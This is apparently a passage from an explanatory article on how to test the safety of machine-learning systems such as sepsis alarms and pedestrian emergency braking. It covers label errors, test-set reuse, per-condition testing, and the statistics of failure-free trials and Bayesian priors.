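Sepsis is harder to label, because researchers have to infer it from hospital records. How to define it was part of the dispute over Epic's first version. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but said it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The same alarm can therefore have very different scores depending on how researchers define sepsis, even when their calculations are correct.

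The labels in the 2026 study have a different weakness. They count a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so they leave out anyone whose sepsis the doctors never recognised. An alarm would help those patients most, but missing them does not lower its score. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the first version did badly partly because it used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who prescribe antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so an alarm that relies on the prescription may, like the network that recognised chest drains, detect only what doctors already know.

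Pedestrian labels can fail in a similar way. Annotators may overlook someone in dark clothing whom the network also overlooks. If this happened 20 times in the invented test, the developers would count 129 misses instead of 149. Annotators may also mark pedestrians who aren't there. If they did this in one encounter per thousand, a perfect network would seem to miss ten people in 10,000 encounters, which is ten times a limit of 1 in 10,000.

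Developers can correct the second kind of mistake fairly easily by rechecking every apparent miss, because there are few of them. The overlooked pedestrians are hidden among thousands of apparently correct results, so developers need an independent source of truth to find them. The hip-fracture study is a good model. The team combined X-ray reports with later scans and surgical records covering at least six months, and surgery confirmed 91% of the fractures.

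### A test set used more than once

Suppose developers train 100 versions of a network, each with a true recall of 97%, and test them all on the same 1,000 clips of pedestrians. Each version should miss about 30, but some will miss fewer by luck. If their errors are independent, the best version will miss about 17, and the developers will report its recall as 98.3%, even though its recall on new clips will still be 97%.

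Selection distorts scores on small groups even more. If every version has a true recall of 60% on the 200 dark encounters, the best of the 100 will score about 69%. Real versions of one network tend to miss the same clips, so the distortion is usually smaller than in these examples, but developers need fresh data to measure it.

For this to happen, developers only have to use the test results to make a decision, such as which version to keep or where to set the threshold, even if nobody trains on the test set. The hip-fracture study openly reports a fairly harmless example. After seeing the poor sensitivity at Stanford, the team used the 81 Stanford images to pick a threshold of 0.0001, and reported a sensitivity of 97.4% on those same images. At this threshold the network also wrongly flagged about 12% of the healthy hips. These figures show that the network still separates fractures from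 healthy hips at Stanford, but a hospital would need new images to learn how well the threshold works.

Under AMLAS, developers whose network fails verification go back to an earlier stage. If they fix the problem and repeat the test on the same data, it is no longer an independent test, because they have used those data to guide development. Auditing a test set's errors by eye, which exposed both the chest drains and the deformed bones, has the same effect. Developers can avoid this by auditing one set of data, keeping another for a final test, and replacing the final set if the network fails. This is difficult for rare, dangerous cases, because developers have so few of them to divide.

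### Equal scores from different networks

Two networks can both detect 98.7% of the pedestrians in a test, even if one relies mainly on legs and the other on heads and shoulders. Their scores are the same because nearly all the test clips show both. On the road, only the first network would detect a woman whose umbrella hides her head and shoulders.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. To test for this, they trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet with the same design, data and settings, changing only the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. They then tested all 50 on ordinary images and on heavily altered copies.

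| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The 50 classifiers' accuracies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the accuracies on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst classifiers were about 11 percentage points apart. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which classifiers would do well on the altered ones. A larger model, trained on far more data, showed the same pattern, with a spread of 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 on images with altered contrast.

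The team found similar differences in a medical system that detects eye disease in diabetic patients. Ten versions, differing only in the random seed, varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them gave equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new type. The effect was sometimes weaker. The 50 ImageNet classifiers, for example, varied only about twice as much on photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings as on comparable ordinary images.

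Developers therefore can't assume that one network's result in a test under unusual conditions will hold for a second network trained in the same way, let alone one trained on new data. But if many networks have the same average score, developers can choose one that also does well in the dark, perhaps without losing any accuracy in daylight. They need to test the networks in the dark to identify it.

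These experiments are from 2020, but the underlying problem remains. In its 2025 report, the National Academies committee identified a need for research on practical methods to prevent, or at least detect, learning from non-causal patterns. It also concluded that general performance metrics are usually not enough to evaluate safety.

### What averages are good for

Average scores are still useful for comparing models. Wong and colleagues compared both versions of the sepsis alarm on the same patients in 2026. The first version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four health systems, and the second version did better in every system, at every threshold. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. The comparison gives them a strong reason to consider switching, but it does not show that the second version is safe.

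A general deterioration also shows up quickly in an average, because the average uses all the data. In the invented pedestrian test, the standard error is about 0.1 percentage points for overall recall, compared with 3.5 points for recall on the 200 dark encounters. Developers would notice at once if a software update reduced overall recall from 98.7% to 97%, but they could not distinguish a drop of the same size on unlit streets from sampling error.

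A bad average score can refute a safety claim, even though a good one would not establish it. If the encounters are representative and the labels are correct, 129 misses in 10,000 encounters rule out a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 or lower.

Sometimes the claim is itself about an average. A hospital needs the overall rate to predict how many alerts its nurses will receive, and a manufacturer needs it to estimate how many pedestrians its fleet will fail to detect in a year. Even the safety claim in the first section, at most one failure to brake in 10,000 encounters by day and night, is an average over those conditions. Somebody could reasonably argue that the average is what matters, since it determines how many people get hurt.

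That argument works only if the mix of conditions stays the same. If dark encounters rose from 2% to 10% of the total, as they might for a fleet of night-time delivery vans, the same network's recall would fall from 98.7% to about 95.6%. The overall figure also understates the risk to somebody who walks home along an unlit road every evening, whom the network misses 40% of the time. The National Academies committee proposes dividing benchmark data into scenarios, estimating the severity of harm in each, and requiring the risk to stay below the tolerable level for a range of possible mixes.

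An extremely good average does limit the miss rate in every group. If a group makes up 2% of encounters, its miss rate can be at most 50 times the overall rate, which happens when every miss falls in that group. An overall miss rate of 1 in 500,000 would therefore guarantee a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 on unlit streets. An overall recall of 98.7% guarantees only that the network misses at most about 65% of the people there.

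## Testing each dangerous condition separately

To find out how many people a network misses on unlit streets, developers have to count those misses separately. They can then recover the overall miss rate by multiplying the rate in each condition by that condition's share of encounters and adding up the results:

overall rate = (share₁ × rate₁) + (share₂ × rate₂) + …

In the invented pedestrian test, good light contributes 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.49% and unlit streets contribute 0.02 × 40% = 0.80%, for a total of 1.29%.

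Because the shares add up to 1, the overall rate cannot exceed the rate in the worst condition. A network that misses at most 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in every condition will therefore miss at most 1 in 10,000 in any mix of those conditions, including the mix encountered by a fleet of night-time delivery vans. According to Patel and Jung (2026) in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, this argument requires that each test unit belong to exactly one condition and that the cases within a condition resemble those on the road. If everyone on the unlit streets in the test wore a pale coat, the result would be weak evidence of how often the network misses people in dark coats.

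Setting the same limit for every condition can be stricter than necessary if only the total number of missed pedestrians matters. If 2% of encounters happen on unlit streets, a developer could allow 1 miss in 1,000 there and still keep the overall rate at 1 in 10,000 by holding the rate in good light to 1 in 12,250. But if unlit streets rose to 10% of encounters, the overall rate would be 1.7 times the limit.

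### Pedestrian braking in the dark

Crash records show that real AEB systems work much better in some conditions than in others. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared US cars with and without pedestrian AEB, using models that offered it as an option. Cars with the system had 25% to 27% fewer pedestrian crashes, depending on the method. Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by insurers. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reports her results by lighting, with a reduction of 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light, but no difference on unlit roads at night. She also found no benefit on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

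Only about 650 of the nearly 1,500 crashes had records detailed enough for this analysis, so the result for unlit roads is less certain than the average, and a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The difference still matters because over a third of pedestrian deaths occur in dark, unlit conditions, according to IIHS and HLDI's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022). If AEB prevented none of those deaths and a third of all others, it would prevent at most about 22% of pedestrian deaths.

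Closed-track tests suggest that the car's own lights explain part of the difference. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles. They estimated that the average system could stop in time at speeds up to 67 km/h by day, 49 km/h at night with low beams, and 67 km/h at night with high beams.

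Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing the road at night, varying the mannequin's clothes and the lighting at the crossing. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. These collisions happened at a speed from which the average car should stop in time, even on low beams.

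The table, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), shows how much the two worse performers slowed on average with low beams. A 100% reduction means the car stopped in time. Lux is a unit of illumination, and US federal guidance recommends 20 lux for crossings.

| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on black | White clothes |
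|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| CX-5, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, which mark the joints and limbs so that human drivers quickly recognise the pattern of movement as a person. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the AEB systems may have detected disconnected segments instead of a human shape, but did not establish the cause.

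Clothing and lighting also interact. The reflective jacket improved the CX-5's performance on an unlit crossing but worsened it at 20 lux. The CR-V did better with white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. Developers who tested all the clothes at one light level, and all the light levels with one set of clothes, could not have predicted these results.

The CR-V had earlier earned a rating of "advanced", one step below the top, in IIHS's standard night test, in which the mannequins wear black shirts and blue trousers. The rating was correct for those clothes but a poor indicator of how the car would perform with the other outfits.

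These percentages are averages, with equal or nearly equal weights, over combinations that the researchers chose, so they do not estimate how often the cars hit people at night. Each combination also had few runs, because the researchers stopped early if a car clearly passed or failed. The Forester made 53 runs in 26 combinations, about two in each. If runs are independent, two runs without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true collision rate as high as 78%. Runs on a track are probably more repeatable than this calculation assumes, but the same is not true of driving on real roads.

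AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) partly answers the objection that nobody wears reflective strips on black clothes. AAA, the American motoring association, tested four cars from 2024 and 2025 with clothing that meets the US standard for road workers. The clothing did no harm by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, depending on the car. With ordinary clothes, the cars avoided 60% of night-time collisions, compared with none in AAA's similar tests in 2019, so the technology is improving.

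### Carrying a result from one condition to another

Patel and Jung propose a statistical test to check whether a good result in clear weather still holds in rain. They try it on a detector that finds cars in lidar data, and study wrong detections, which can make a car brake or steer for something that isn't there.

The detector combines four networks trained from different random seeds. It treats a detection as uncertain if the networks disagree about the position of the car, or if they have little confidence that a car is there. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The quantity to control is the false acceptance proportion, the share of wrong detections among those the system accepts, calculated for each frame and then averaged over frames. The test has four steps:

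1. Using part of the data from one condition, such as clear weather, choose a threshold that keeps the false acceptance proportion within a limit, with 95% confidence.
2. Apply that threshold, unchanged, to data from another condition, such as rain.
3. Calculate a 95% confidence interval for the false acceptance proportion there.
4. If the whole interval is within the limit, the result is "applicable" in rain. If the whole interval is above the limit, it is "not applicable". If the limit falls inside the interval, the outcome is "not determined".

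Sometimes no threshold passes the first step, and the test ends there. When the outcome is undetermined, the rate could still be above the limit, so Patel and Jung recommend treating the condition as unverified and recording more data.

They applied the test to KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded driving, each with its own detector. They moved thresholds between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between the two collections. Before seeing any results, they set target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and looser limits of 5% and 10% for exploration.

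With each frame counted as an independent trial, thresholds chosen in easy conditions often failed in hard ones. At the 10% limit, moving a threshold to far distance or to rain gave a result of "not applicable" for at least one of the two uncertainty measures in at least four of five random divisions of the data. Moves in the opposite direction passed. At the 1% limit, the only move that failed in all five divisions was from nuScenes to KITTI. A threshold chosen at far distance on nuScenes also failed at near distance, an easier condition, in three of the five.

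The change from clear weather to rain is the most instructive case because AUROC rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, even though the false acceptance proportion rose from 0.09 to 0.17, well above the limit of 0.10. AUROC here measures how well the uncertainty score separates correct detections from wrong ones.

AUROC does not depend on the share of detections that are wrong, which rose from 33% in clear weather to 42% in rain. If the threshold rejected the same fractions of correct and wrong detections in both conditions, that increase alone would raise the share of wrong detections among accepted ones from 12% to about 17%, which matches what Patel and Jung measured. The false acceptance proportion rose more because it gives every frame equal weight, and the wrong detections were spread differently over the frames in rain. For example, a wrong detection counts ten times as much when it is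 the only accepted detection in a frame as when the frame has ten accepted detections in total.

This comparison is only weak evidence that rain was the cause. There were only 24 rainy scenes, and they also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic. A scene counted as rainy if its description contained the word "rain", so some may show only a wet road.

The move from nuScenes to KITTI failed for another reason. AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.905, but uncertainty scores were generally lower on KITTI, so the old threshold let through about 25% of the wrong detections instead of 8%. The hip-fracture network had a similar problem at Stanford.

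The thresholds that passed at the 1% limit kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and some kept almost none. A system that rejects everything makes no false acceptances, so it passes this test even though it leaves the car with no detections. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second limit, on missed objects, tested in the same conditions. The 29% also leaves out cars that the four networks had already failed to agree on. On nuScenes, the detections that survived their vote matched only 40% of the cars marked by annotators, a count that includes distant and hidden cars. These detectors were fairly weak, partly because the researchers trained them on nuScenes for only half the usual time, so a commercial system might keep many more correct detections.

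### Counting frames or recorded sequences

All these results are calculated as if frames were independent, although neighbouring frames look nearly the same. In nuScenes, a scene lasts about 20 seconds and has an annotated frame every half second. The 6,019 frames used for testing come from only 150 scenes.

Patel and Jung repeated the analysis, treating each recorded sequence, rather than each frame, as one trial. The number of outcomes that were either "applicable" or "not applicable" fell from 168 of 240 to only 5, all of them passes at the 10% limit. The failures in rain and at far distance became undetermined or disappeared because there were too few sequences to choose a threshold.

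The data contained too few scenes to support a safety claim about rain. At the 1% limit, choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent trials and testing it takes another 368, even if the system accepts no wrong detection in any of them. Each half of the rain data contained between 9 and 12 scenes. The frame-level results are still good evidence of how a threshold can fail without a drop in AUROC.

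Counting a whole scene as one trial may be too strict, since a car passes many different objects in 20 seconds. A standard formula for clustered data gives a compromise. If each scene has m frames and the results of two frames from the same scene have a correlation of ρ, then n frames estimate an average about as precisely as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 6,000 frames come from scenes of 40 frames each, a correlation of 0.1 leaves about 1,220 effective frames, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 293. Even a modest correlation removes most of the apparent evidence. Developers would have to measure the correlation in each condition, which Patel and Jung leave for future work. They also note that the true effective number could be lower than the number of scenes, because several scenes can come from one drive.

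### Limits for each driving scenario

Conditions can also describe what the car is trying to do. In *When and How Severely*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), who work at NVIDIA, studied one of the company's driving models, which takes camera images and produces a planned path with a short written explanation. They added random noise to 1,996 video clips at strengths of 10, 30, 50 and 70. For each kind of scenario, they looked for the highest strength at which the path's average error stayed within 15% of its value on clean images. Across all clips, that limit was 50.

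The last column of the table covers cases in which the noise changed the model's explanation. It gives the share of those cases in which the noise also moved the planned path by an amount in the two largest of six size bands.

| Scenario | Clips | Noise limit | 95% interval | Large changes of path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 213 | 50 | 10–70 | 2.9% |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 50 | 30–70 | 3.0% |
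| Passing | 177 | 70 | 30–70 | 3.3% |
| Turning right | 40 | 70 | 50–70 | 6.8% |
| Stop signal | 302 | 70 | 50–70 | 11.8% |
| Intersection | 344 | 70 | 50–70 | 8.8% |
| Edging right | 7 | 30 | 30–70 | 13.6% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that the data rule out a single noise limit for all scenarios. That seems too strong, because every interval in the table contains both 50 and 70. The overall limit was also only narrowly 50 instead of 70. For the clips with a classified scenario, the average error at a noise strength of 70 was 2.214 metres, 5 millimetres above the acceptable maximum of 2.209.

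The last column is more convincing. The model tolerated as much noise at stop signals as in any other scenario, but large changes of path were about four times as common there as in lane keeping. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that traffic lights remain visible through heavy noise, so mistakes are rare, but that a mistake there can make the vehicle drive on instead of stopping. Developers who raised the noise limit at stop signals because the average error remained acceptable would therefore be allowing more noise where a failure could be especially serious. The study did not record collisions, so the size of the path change is only a stand-in for harm.

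### Who chooses the conditions

Regulators choose some of the dangerous conditions to test. In 2024, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking (AEB) to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. IIHS and its sister organisation HLDI had petitioned for braking in all light conditions two years earlier. Under such a rule, excellent daytime results cannot make up for poor results at night. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, citing test results in which systems struggled at high speeds and in low light, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026).

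Rating organisations have a similar influence. In 2019, IIHS began requiring a good result in its daylight pedestrian test for its safety awards. The share of tested vehicles with the top rating rose from one in five to nearly half in two years. IIHS then ran the same test in darkness on eight small SUVs. On low beams, those with cameras generally fell from the top rating to the lowest passing one. The daylight test had helped to spread AEB, but it gave manufacturers no reason to make AEB work at night. IIHS later added a night test. Kidd and Spivey worry that standard mannequins create the same problem by encouraging manufacturers to design for the mannequin, and they recommend that testers vary its clothes.

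Manufacturers make most of the remaining choices when they define the ODD and list the triggering conditions within it. A manufacturer could exclude unlit roads from the ODD and truthfully claim a low miss rate everywhere else. The claim would be honest if AEB switched off on unlit roads and alerted the driver, but the exclusion would not protect anyone crossing those roads.

Even the choice of boundary between two conditions can affect the result. Patel and Jung divided near from far at the median distance of the detections, which was 34.8 metres on KITTI and 21.4 metres on nuScenes, so a car 30 metres away counted as near in KITTI and far in nuScenes. They fixed this rule in advance, but developers who could move the boundary after seeing the results might find a position where both sides pass.

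### How thin the data become

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method for tracking many conditions at once. It divides the ODD into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate estimate of the detector's performance in each, along with the estimate's uncertainty. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs. As new data arrive from the road, the method updates only the situations they could belong to.

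They tested it with a detector on a public collection of driving images. Here are their results for people.

| Situation | People in the images | Detected | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

If the misses are independent, even 22 people are enough to show that recall in fog at dawn or dusk is below about 45%. A small sample can reveal poor performance, but developers need far more data to show that a detector rarely fails, because even a mediocre one may get through a handful of trials without a miss.

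Herd and colleagues report that their combined estimate has the same expected recall as the pooled one, 65%, but about 21 times as much uncertainty. In their method, the uncertainty of an estimate is roughly 2 divided by the number of observations, so splitting the data into 20 situations and averaging their uncertainties, weighted by frequency, would multiply the total by about 20, however similar the situations were. The ratio therefore does not mean that the error bar is 21 times as wide, and the separate estimates are more informative than the ratio.

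With very little data, an estimate mostly reflects the starting assumption. The collection contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. The method still estimates recall at 33%, because it starts from 50% and gives that assumption twice the weight of a single observation. Herd and colleagues mark the estimate as highly uncertain and rightly treat it as a reason to run more tests.

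Each added condition multiplies the number of situations to test. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% in each combination, developers would need at least 299 independent trials per combination with no failures, or about 306,000 trials in all. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 31 million.

Testing more conditions also makes it more likely that one above the limit will pass by chance. Suppose developers test 20 conditions and restrict the ODD to those that pass. If five of the 20 are actually just above the limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 23% chance that at least one passes. Patel and Jung advise dividing the permitted error probability by the number of results the argument relies on. For 20 conditions, this roughly doubles the number of trials needed for each, from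 299 to 597.

Developers can record rare conditions more often than they occur, for example by sending test cars out whenever fog is forecast. This distorts the overall average, but they can correct it afterwards by weighting each condition by its real frequency. They can also merge conditions, but this hides differences within them. A single "night" category, for example, does not distinguish people in black clothes from people wearing reflective strips. Dividing the data does not help with conditions that nobody has thought of.

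Herd and colleagues suggest models that share information between situations, so that results from fog by day and from clear evenings help to estimate performance in fog at dusk. Such a model needs far less data, but it has to assume something about how conditions combine. On an unlit crossing, the CR-V did not slow for either black or white clothes. At 10 lux, it slowed by 9% for black and 95% for white. A model that added the separate effects of clothing and lighting would not have captured that the effect of clothing depended on lighting.

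## How much failure-free testing a rare hazard requires

The figure of 299 failure-free trials for each combination of conditions comes from a short calculation. Suppose a car fails to brake in a share p of its encounters with pedestrians, and the encounters are independent. The chance that it gets through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Developers choose n so that a car at the limit, or above it, has at most a small chance δ of passing by luck. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives the zero-failure bound:

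n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln δ is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, n tests without a failure show that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free tests at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,000 |
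| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 3,000,000 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more tests, but making the failure-rate limit ten times lower requires ten times as many.

The first section's claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000 encounters therefore requires 29,956 encounters without a failure. These encounters must resemble those on the road, the network must not change during testing, and neighbouring video frames do not count as separate trials. If 2% of encounters happen on unlit streets, developers would need about 1.5 million encounters in ordinary driving to support the same limit for those streets alone.

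### Counting miles instead of trials

Some hazards, such as unnecessary braking, can't be divided naturally into separate trials, so developers can measure distance or time instead. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in t miles is e^(−λt), so the bound becomes t ≥ −ln δ / λ, or about 3/λ when δ = 0.05.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), from the research organisation RAND, applies this to self-driving cars. In 2013, US traffic crashes caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

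A larger fleet of 10,000 cars would cover the distance in about 46 days, but all of them would be unproven cars on public roads. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many driverless cars are in use.

The 275 million miles are also a minimum, because they assume no deaths during the test. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distance needed to measure a car's death rate to within 20% and the distance needed to show that a car is 20% safer than human drivers. In the second calculation, a car that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing.

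| Miles needed at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No failures, rate at most the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate measured to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate shown to be 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

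Developers can test claims about crashes long before they can test claims about deaths. Inferring the death rate from the crash rate would be risky, because self-driving cars may have a different mix of minor and fatal crashes from human drivers. The death rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might not match them at the end.

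### What a failure costs

A single failure does not refute a claim about a failure rate, but the test must then be longer to support the claim. If a car exactly at the claimed limit would average m failures during the test, its chance of having at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m). This chance falls to 5% when m is 4.74, compared with 3.00 for a test without failures.

| Failures allowed | m | Encounters, limit 1 in 10,000 | Miles, human death rate |
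|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 30,000 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 47,400 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 63,000 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.51 | 105,100 | 964 million |

One failure raises the required number of encounters by 58%. Developers have to decide how many failures to allow before they start testing. If they plan for none, see one, and then extend the test to 47,400 encounters, a car whose failure rate is exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If they repair the network after the failure, they have a new network, and the old tests no longer count directly towards the claim.

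### Why tests cannot demonstrate very low rates

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), a NASA paper, considers software with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. Such a program fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers running a single copy would wait an average of about 1.1 million years for the first failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

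Butler and Finelli explain that software has a failure rate, even though the program is fixed and does not wear out, because its inputs arrive at random and some of them expose a design flaw. The same explanation applies to a trained network. Their calculation assumes that each input has the same probability of causing a failure and that testers see only the inputs and outputs. They then consider several ways to shorten the test.

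Engineers could repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement, but reaching the flight target could still require an impractical amount of testing. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the flight target is equivalent to a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. Even if the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach it, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

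Testers could also run the software faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day. If each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months. Flight-control software handles ten or more inputs a second, so running it faster saves little time unless a simulation can concentrate on the dangerous inputs. Somebody also has to check that each answer is correct.

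Redundancy helps less than it would if programs failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. If three separately written programs each fail once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two are wrong together. With independent failures, that would happen about 3 times in 10¹² runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together far more often than independence would predict.

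The same doubt applies to a car with a camera and a radar. Suppose each misses 1 pedestrian in 100. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. But if certain pedestrians are hard for both sensors to detect, the rate might be 1 in 1,000, and 299 tests of the two sensors together would have only a 26% chance of revealing a joint miss. To show that joint misses are rare enough, developers have to test for them directly, which takes as many encounters as testing the whole car.

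Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from the way software improves. They analysed a command and control system whose programmers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Programmers find the most frequent faults first, so each later repair removes a rarer one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by running the software for a long time without failures.

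They think such strict targets are meaningful. A rate of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour still implies about a 10% chance of at least one in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which seems reasonable to demand. But they argue that nobody can show in advance that complex software meets the target. They concluded that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, would raise the level of reliability that engineers can validate, but not enough to reach the target.

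These arguments concern what can be demonstrated, and software may still be that reliable. In a talk looking back on the debate, Strigini (2025) points to the remarkable safety of scheduled air transport. He also recalls Littlewood asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a requirement of 10⁻⁹ into a claimed fact. He thinks stating the argument formally can expose an outlandish claim and lead to a similar, usually more modest claim that engineers can support. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that if they merely follow a standard where they could measure reliability, they may miss chances to reduce risk.

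Developers can readily test for a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 encounters, but that limit may not be strict enough. If a million cars each had one encounter a year in which only AEB could prevent a collision, it would allow 100 failures a year. Allowing only one would require a limit of 1 in a million, which would take about 3 million failure-free encounters to demonstrate.

### Counting other knowledge

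Developers usually know more about a network than its test results show, and ignoring that knowledge seems wasteful. The zero-failure bound also doesn't account for how many of the networks tested are bad. Suppose 100 networks take a test designed for 95% confidence. Ten of them never fail, and the other 90 have failure rates just above the limit. All ten good networks pass, along with four or five of the bad ones, so only about 69% of the networks that pass are good.

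Bayesian inference corrects for this by starting from a prior, a statement of how likely each failure rate is before the test. The conclusion can depend heavily on the prior, and few engineers could honestly give a probability for every possible rate. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and others have applied to self-driving cars, requires only a partial prior. For example, engineers might be 90% sure that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The method then uses the complete prior that fits this belief and leads to the least favourable conclusion.

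For a test without failures, the worst case is easy to find. Let θ be the engineers' prior probability that the rate is at most ε, where ε is lower than the limit p. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, where a good system is least likely to pass. It puts the rest just above p, where a bad system is most likely to pass. After n failure-free tests, the odds that the rate is within the limit are at least:

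θ / (1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so:

n ≥ [ln 19 − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

The table applies this to a limit of 1 in 10,000, with a prior belief that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000.

| Prior probability of the belief | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,100 |
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The number of tests the method requires depends heavily on the prior. It requires fewer than the 29,956 tests of the zero-failure bound only if the prior exceeds about 56%. At 90%, it saves nearly three quarters of those tests, and engineers who were already 95% sure would need none.

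The belief also concerns a rate ten times lower than the limit. To support it by testing alone, developers would need about 230,000 failure-free encounters for 90% confidence, so they have to base it on other knowledge, such as the record of an earlier version. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) acknowledges that earlier Bayesian work by members of the same team did not discuss where to obtain such knowledge.

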